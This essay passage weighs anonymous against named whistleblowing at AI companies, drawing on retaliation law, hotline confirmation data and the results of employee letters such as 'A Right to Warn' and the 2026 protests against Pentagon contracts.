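A retaliation claim usually requires proof that the employer knew, or at least suspected, who made the report. People who report anonymously are safer as long as the employer can't guess who they are, but if it guesses correctly and retaliates, they have a weaker case because this is harder to prove.

AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure alone doesn't show that a company's own channels are riskier than others. If more than 95% of workers first try to solve a problem internally, as Gold writes, internal reporters would make up most of the cases even if every channel were equally dangerous.

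Suppose an engineer at a large California laboratory learns that the company released a model without running a biological weapons test promised in its published safety framework. Breaking that promise can violate SB 53, so California law protects a report about it. Only six people know about the skipped test. Two weeks after the engineer reports it, the company fires them for "poor performance". The engineer's position depends on how they made the report.

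| Question | Hidden: unsigned report to the hotline | Known to a lawyer, who reports to the Attorney General | Open: signed report to a manager and the Attorney General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the name? | Nobody | The lawyer | The company and the state |
| How can investigators ask questions? | Through the hotline's inbox, if the engineer checks it | Through the lawyer | Directly |
| Can the engineer prove they made the report? | Perhaps, if they kept the login code | Yes, from the lawyer's dated records | Yes |
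| Can they prove the company knew? | Only with evidence that it guessed | Only with evidence that it guessed | Yes |

Anonymous reports are also the hardest to investigate. Suppose an engineer reports that "the company skipped a safety test." That may be too vague to follow up. Naming the test and the date would allow an investigator to check the logs, but would also narrow the possible sources to six people. If the investigator then asks for a document that only two people can open, the engineer must choose between supporting the claim and staying anonymous.

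A lawyer can solve part of the problem by proving that the engineer made the report and helping them decide how much detail is safe to send. But the lawyer's records don't show what managers knew. If the engineer notices that managers have become suspicious, the lawyer can tell the company who made the report before it acts against them. The company then can't claim it didn't know if it later dismisses the engineer, but the engineer loses any remaining chance of staying anonymous.

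Signing the report gives the engineer the strongest legal case, because the company clearly knew who wrote it and a dismissal two weeks later looks suspicious. The company can still try to prove that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway. The law also would not clearly protect the engineer for publishing the same signed account in a newspaper.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone who raises a concern under their own name has a 30% chance of being fired and, if fired, a 50% chance of winning in court. Their risk of losing the job and getting nothing is 15%. If an anonymous employee who is fired has only a 10% chance of winning, anonymity is the better choice when it reduces the chance of being fired below about 17%. It probably would for one of 4,000 employees making a general complaint, but it might not for one of six people who knew about a skipped test, especially one who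 had already complained to a manager. Even a successful lawsuit can take years, so many people would choose anonymity even if their chance of being fired were somewhat above 17%.

### Do recipients believe unnamed reports?

Recipients tend to trust anonymous reports less. Guthrie, Norman and Rose (2012), in *Chief Audit Executives' Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations*, asked senior internal auditors to assess a report of financial wrongdoing. Those told that the report was anonymous found it less credible than those told that it came from an identified person. The case was imaginary and concerned accounts, so a safety team judging a technical claim might react differently.

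Data from real hotlines also show a gap between anonymous and named reports. NAVEX, the firm whose tool Anthropic uses, publishes annual figures from several thousand organisations across many industries that together receive more than a million reports a year. At a typical organisation, more than half of reports are anonymous. In recent years, investigators have confirmed very roughly a third to two-fifths of anonymous reports, compared with about half of named ones.

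An organisation that ignored anonymous reports would miss many real problems. Suppose an organisation receives 55 anonymous reports and 45 named ones, and confirms 36% of the anonymous reports and 48% of the named ones. That makes about 20 confirmed anonymous reports and 22 confirmed named ones, so nearly half of the confirmed problems were reported anonymously.

Anonymous reports could have a lower confirmation rate even if the people who send them are just as honest. Investigators may fail to confirm a true report because they can't ask the sender where to look, though a two-way inbox should help with this. People may also be more likely to withhold their names when they accuse someone powerful. Employers decide for themselves whether to count a report as confirmed, and they may be reluctant to confirm accusations against their own leaders.

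Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied hotline records from more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies whose staff used the hotline more tended to face fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines later. This suggests that hotlines help managers fix problems early, but staff may also trust the hotline more at companies that are already well run. None of these studies focused on AI laboratories, where disputes are often about how dangerous something might become rather than whether someone broke a rule.

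AIWI has collected the cases of six named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous reports from AI and other technology companies. The successes it highlights include testimony that shaped EU and UK internet safety laws, and safety reports that contributed to a recall of two million vehicles. Named people can testify and answer questions, which may explain some of their influence. But an anonymous report that leads a company to quietly fix a model might never appear in such a collection.

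### What did the 2024 letter achieve?

OpenAI began removing its restrictive exit terms after Vox reported on them, the month before "A Right to Warn" was published, so the letter did not prompt that decision. Vox's reporting depended on leaked documents and on Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused, under his own name, to sign the terms.

The letter did not cause OpenAI to create its anonymous hotline either, because the company had already opened it in April, according to the web page for OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*. When the letter came out, the company pointed to the hotline and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

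The letter had a clearer influence on lawmakers. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 1047, an AI safety bill, quoted the letter's warning that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and presented the bill as a way to strengthen the weak information-sharing duties the signers had described. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but a year later he signed SB 53, which provides for an anonymous internal process and reports to directors. The signers had asked for something similar, so the letter may have contributed, but in SB 53's findings the legislature instead credits an expert report that Newsom had commissioned.

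Two of the signers' requests remain largely unmet in the United States: an anonymous way to raise concerns with an independent expert body, and protection for people who publish confidential risk information as a last resort.

### The complaint that the signers gave few details

Some readers thought the 2024 signers had told the public too little. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article. Kokotajlo said some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. In *The Open Letter*, Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, complained that the signers had written about legal agreements instead of dangers such as bias, misinformation and loss of control. Hammond thought people so talented were in a position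 to speak out and take the consequences.

The signers' answer, given in the letter itself, was that confidentiality agreements prevented them from saying more. That is a good reason for withholding evidence, since an internal test result or a record of a safety meeting would normally be confidential, and OpenAI had dropped its ban on criticism but not on revealing secrets. It is a weaker reason for withholding opinions, because by June most former OpenAI employees were free to say which of the company's policies they thought reckless and what safer ones would look like.

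On the day the letter appeared, former employee Leopold Aschenbrenner released a 165-page paper under his own name about the path to superintelligence and its dangers. Platformer preferred the paper to the letter. But a forecast about technology requires fewer company secrets than an accusation about how a company tested a particular model. Thirteen people also had to agree on the letter's wording, and six of them had to avoid any detail that might identify them.

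### What happened after the Pentagon letters?

"We Will Not Be Divided" did not stop OpenAI from making a deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI made the deal within hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, apparently on terms Anthropic had rejected, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*. The letter had been public for only about a day and had a few hundred signers, so OpenAI's decision is a poor test of what a larger campaign could do. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal. She said surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation deserved more deliberation.

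Google is a better test because its employees had about two months to persuade the company, first through the February letter and then through the April petition to their chief executive. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements to provide AI for classified networks.

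In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, researcher Alex Turner describes trying to stop the deal from inside. He lobbied Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and proposed a framework for such agreements that, he says, nobody evaluated. By his account, senior managers insisted that Google would not give in to the Pentagon, and then the company quietly signed. Dean had publicly supported Anthropic in court, but even a senior, well-known ally was not enough to prevent the deal.

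Some opponents then resigned, which attracts attention but also removes opponents from the company. A Google director resigned over the contracts in June, according to Collins (2026) in *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*. Sofia Liguori resigned in October over existing military work rather than a future AI catastrophe, according to Biddle (2026) in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*.

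Google employees had more success in 2018, when their objections contributed to the company's decision not to renew its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse images from military drones. Nolan notes that Amazon and Microsoft then took over the work, so the protest affected Google's actions more than the military's capabilities. In 2026, the government had just tried to cut Anthropic out of federal business for refusing its terms. The threat of similar treatment gave Google a reason to sign that it did not have in 2018, though no public evidence shows how much it mattered.

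Google's staff won a concession in November 2026, when the company promised not to enforce its non-disparagement clause against former UK employees. The promise came soon after the internal protests and Liguori's public breach of the clause, which suggests that the pressure worked. Google also gave up much less by making this promise than it would have by dropping a Pentagon contract.

The results of "Pacing the Frontier" are harder to judge. Two months after employees published it, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised, among other things, to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding". The petition sought an international system for slowing AI development, which an outside auditor does not provide, and no public evidence shows that the petition led to the accord.
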